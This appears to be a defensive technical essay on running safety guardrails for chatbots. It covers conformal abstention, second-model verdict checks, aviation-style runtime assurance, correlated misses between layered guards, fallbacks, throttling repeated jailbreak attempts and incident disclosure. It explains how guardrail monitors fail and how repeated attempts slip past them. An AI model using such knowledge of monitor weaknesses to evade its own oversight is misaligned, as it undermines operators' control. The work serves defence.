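After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adjust to the new traffic without new labels. For each input, it uses a conformal method, related to the one for setting thresholds, to list the labels it can't rule out. The list should include the correct label 90% of the time, and the system abstains if the list contains both "harmful" and "harmless" or neither. To adjust, the system reweights the old labelled examples using a small model trained to tell old inputs from new ones.

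For three of the four classifiers, this small model separated old examples from new ones so completely that every old example got the same minimum weight, and the adjustment did almost nothing. First compressing each classifier's internal activity to 32 numbers helped on public jailbreak prompts. For Llama Guard, the share of lists containing the correct label rose from 55.5% to 88.5%.

That improvement may not be useful in practice. Leong didn't measure how often the system abstained, and a system that always listed both labels would count as correct every time. All the old labelled examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so reweighting couldn't supply the missing harmful examples. The current version of Leong's paper makes 19 corrections to the previous one, another reason to treat the exact figures with caution. An operator who gets an alarm should label a sample of recent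 traffic before changing the threshold.

### Estimating whether a verdict is correct

Some services promise that their staff won't read users' messages, so nobody can label the guardrail's errors on live traffic. In *CorrectGuard*, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) studied a possible substitute for human labels, a second model that estimates whether each of a guardrail's verdicts is right. They built it from 13 public datasets, leaving one out each time to stand in for unfamiliar traffic.

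The best results came from giving GPT-5.4, a general language model from OpenAI, ten labelled examples:

| Guardrail | Verdicts that were correct | Verdicts GPT-5.4 correctly judged right or wrong | Share of wrong verdicts GPT-5.4 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 68% | 79% | 61% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 83% | 62% |

GPT-5.4 was 11 to 26 points more accurate than simply assuming that every verdict was correct, which would give the accuracy in the first column of figures. But because there are only two possible verdicts, deciding that "safe" is wrong means deciding that the input is harmful. GPT-5.4 was in effect a second, more capable guardrail, so an operator who can afford to run it on every input should also test it as the main guardrail.

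Smaller models added less. The best one the team trained for this task, with 14 billion parameters, added 7 to 15 points. The trained models' stated probabilities were also unreliable on unfamiliar datasets, where confidence and accuracy differed by at least 20 points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the estimates to rank verdicts, not to calculate a guardrail's overall accuracy.

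Ranking lets an operator accept the most reliable verdicts and send the rest for another check. With errors kept to 10% of accepted verdicts, the best rankings accepted 24% to 36% of all verdicts, depending on the guardrail. Checking the remaining 64% to 76% again would be expensive. These proportions would differ in live traffic, which contains far fewer attacks than these datasets, but the method would still miss cases where the guardrail and the second model make the same mistake.

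### How other fields contain a component they can't prove

Developers of self-driving cars define the conditions in which the car may drive itself, called its operational design domain. These might include certain streets, speeds and weather. If a driverless car isn't designed for fog and fog arrives during a trip, the car has to bring itself to a safer state, usually by pulling over. With these limits, the developer needs safety evidence only for the stated conditions, but the car has to detect when it is about to leave them. Fog is harder to define and measure than a street boundary, which the car can check against a map.

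Runtime assurance lets aircraft fly with software that engineers can't fully verify. A monitor checks the aircraft's state and gives control to a simple backup when the aircraft gets too close to a safety limit. The switch has to happen while the backup still has time to recover. For example, some F-16 fighters have a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot doesn't react, perhaps after losing consciousness, the system rolls the aircraft upright, climbs, and returns control.

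With this design, engineers need to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the complex component. In a chatbot, the language model is the complex component, the guardrail is the monitor, and a refusal is the backup. The guardrail is therefore the part that engineers would most need to verify, but nobody knows how to verify a reward model. An operator who copies the design gets a useful structure without the assurance it provides in aviation.

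Engineers also build two versions of a component differently and compare their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early examples. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs to control parts of its wings. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected, and the crew had procedures for landing without it. Swedish railway signals near Gothenburg turned red if their two programs disagreed. Both systems responded safely to disagreement, but neither could detect an error that both programs made.

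### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently of each other. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked the results against another program that had passed several million tests.

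Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Yet on some inputs, as many as eight failed together. Each program failed on less than 1% of inputs, but even at a full 1% each, independent failures would make eight programs fail together only about once in five billion tests. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the researchers' conclusion, which rejects independence at the 99% confidence level.

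Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make similar mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem, even when they work alone. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts were hardest. The experiment covers one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, so its failure rates may not apply elsewhere. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described their work inaccurately.

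### What a second guard adds

Operators often recommend several layers of protection, an approach known as defence in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the rate for the whole system only if the layers fail independently. For two guards that each miss a share *p* of harmful requests, with a correlation of ρ between their misses, the general formula is

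share missed by both = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

If each guard misses 1%, the results for a service with 10,000 harmful requests a day are:

| Correlation between misses | Share missed by both | Misses per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 31 |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 51 |
| 1 (identical misses) | 1% | 100 |

If the two guards' misses have a correlation of 0.3, the second guard still catches more than two-thirds of the first guard's misses, but 31 times as many get through both as would if the misses were independent.

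Two guards' misses can be correlated even if the guards share no code or data. Suppose 97% of harmful requests are so obvious that neither guard ever misses them, and each guard independently misses a third of the other 3%. Each guard then misses 1% of all harmful requests, and both miss the same 0.33%, so their misses have a correlation of about 0.33.

Language models appear to share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between the models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors. Upgrading both guards could therefore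 make them more accurate but less independent.

These results don't give a value of ρ for guardrails. Guards with only two possible verdicts always agree when both are wrong, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong on the same item. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. But an unexpected event makes every forecast wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even for good forecasters.

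Direct measurements of how much guards' misses overlap are scarce. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of guards for AI agents, identifies the closest earlier measurement as a test of seven defences on one language model against one attacker. An operator should therefore measure the overlap by running the second guard on harmful items that the first one missed. If the second guard misses 31% of them, the correlation is about 0.3. If the first guard misses 1% of harmful requests, finding 100 misses takes about 10,000 labelled harmful requests. Deliberate attacks find misses faster, but the measured overlap then applies only to those attacks.

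A second guard also adds false rejects if either guard can block a request. Two guards that each block 1% of harmless requests together block 1.99% if their errors are independent, or 1.69% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Guards built differently, such as Anthropic's combination of a probe and a separate classifier, are more likely to be worth the extra false rejects than two similar ones.

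### Restricting what the chatbot may do

A chatbot's nearest equivalent to an operating domain is a list of the subjects, languages and formats it supports. For example, a bank could restrict its assistant to questions about accounts and cards. Testers could then concentrate on those questions, and the assistant would rarely need to discuss chemistry or weapons.

The system still has to recognize when a conversation leaves the permitted subjects. This is harder than checking a car's position, because a conversation has no equivalent of a map and a user can move from card payments to fraud in a few messages. A filter that checks the subject of each message may make the same mistakes as the guardrail it is meant to support. Many people use general-purpose chatbots because they can take the conversation anywhere.

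Limits on actions are easier to enforce than limits on subjects. The bank can prevent its assistant from transferring money, whatever the user says. It can also use fixed, approved text for a few risky subjects, so a mistaken score can't let through a harmful answer from the language model. The operator can set a stricter threshold or offer fewer functions for languages or formats it hasn't tested well.

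### Choosing a fallback

Engineers can check all of a fixed refusal's behaviour in advance, which is also one of the main advantages of a backup controller. The system should also use this refusal when the guardrail gives no verdict. Leong asked three language models that reason before answering to score prompts, and limited each reply to 16 tokens. None returned a valid score in 100 attempts, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. If the surrounding software treats an empty reply as a low-risk score, the guardrail silently stops working.

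The fallback also has to act before the user reads or copies a harmful answer, because deleting it afterward doesn't help much. For high-risk subjects, the operator can hold the text until the guardrail has checked it, although this makes the user wait.

Refusal isn't always safe. A person who asks what to do after mixing two cleaning products may be in danger if the chatbot says nothing useful, and someone describing an overdose or thoughts of suicide also needs more than a standard refusal. For these cases, the operator can prepare fallback messages with basic safety advice and emergency contacts, and have specialists check them. The system then has to choose among the messages, and it should show a general one when no specific message clearly fits.

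Human review can handle cases that a fixed message can't, but only in small numbers. If a narrow classifier refuses 5,000 requests a day and each takes a minute to review, the operator needs about ten full-time reviewers. They may be able to correct a wrongful block within an hour, which is too slow for an emergency. Reviewers also need the authority to release an answer and a written rule for when to do so.

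### Limiting repeated attempts

An operator can apply a stricter threshold to a user after their first blocked request, which makes repeated attempts less likely to succeed while keeping the account open. Suppose a guard normally misses 1% of attempts, and the stricter setting misses 0.1%. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 63% to about 10%. Only users who have had a request blocked face the higher rate of false rejects, and the operator can restore the normal threshold after a day or so.

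The limit should cover the whole conversation and any linked accounts, since someone could otherwise start again after each block. It will do little against someone who already has a working method. It also doesn't prevent people from looking for one on another service that uses the same guardrail, or on their own copy if the developer has published the model.

### Reporting incidents and retraining

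Aviation authorities learn from near misses as well as accidents. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report safety problems. The FAA encourages people to report by waiving penalties for many unintentional violations that they report promptly.

A guardrail's operator can let users report harmful answers and wrongful blocks, but people who succeed in getting forbidden help have no reason to report it. User reports will therefore reveal more wrongful blocks than successful attacks, and the operator still has to search for harmful answers the guardrail missed. If privacy terms prevent staff from reading messages, the operator can ask users to submit the relevant conversation.

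For each incident, the operator should record the prompt and answer, the score and threshold, and the versions of the language model and guardrail. Staff can then search for similar items to see whether the failure was isolated, and add a temporary rule to block the pattern while developers prepare a new version. Developers can retrain the guardrail on variations of the failed input, keeping some back for testing, and recheck its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

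Operators who use the same published guardrail share its weaknesses, so one operator's incident is a warning to the others. But attackers can learn the method from a public report. Software companies often handle this by telling the developer privately and publishing the details after users have had time to install a fix. Guardrail operators can do the same if the developer has a contact for such reports and still updates the model.
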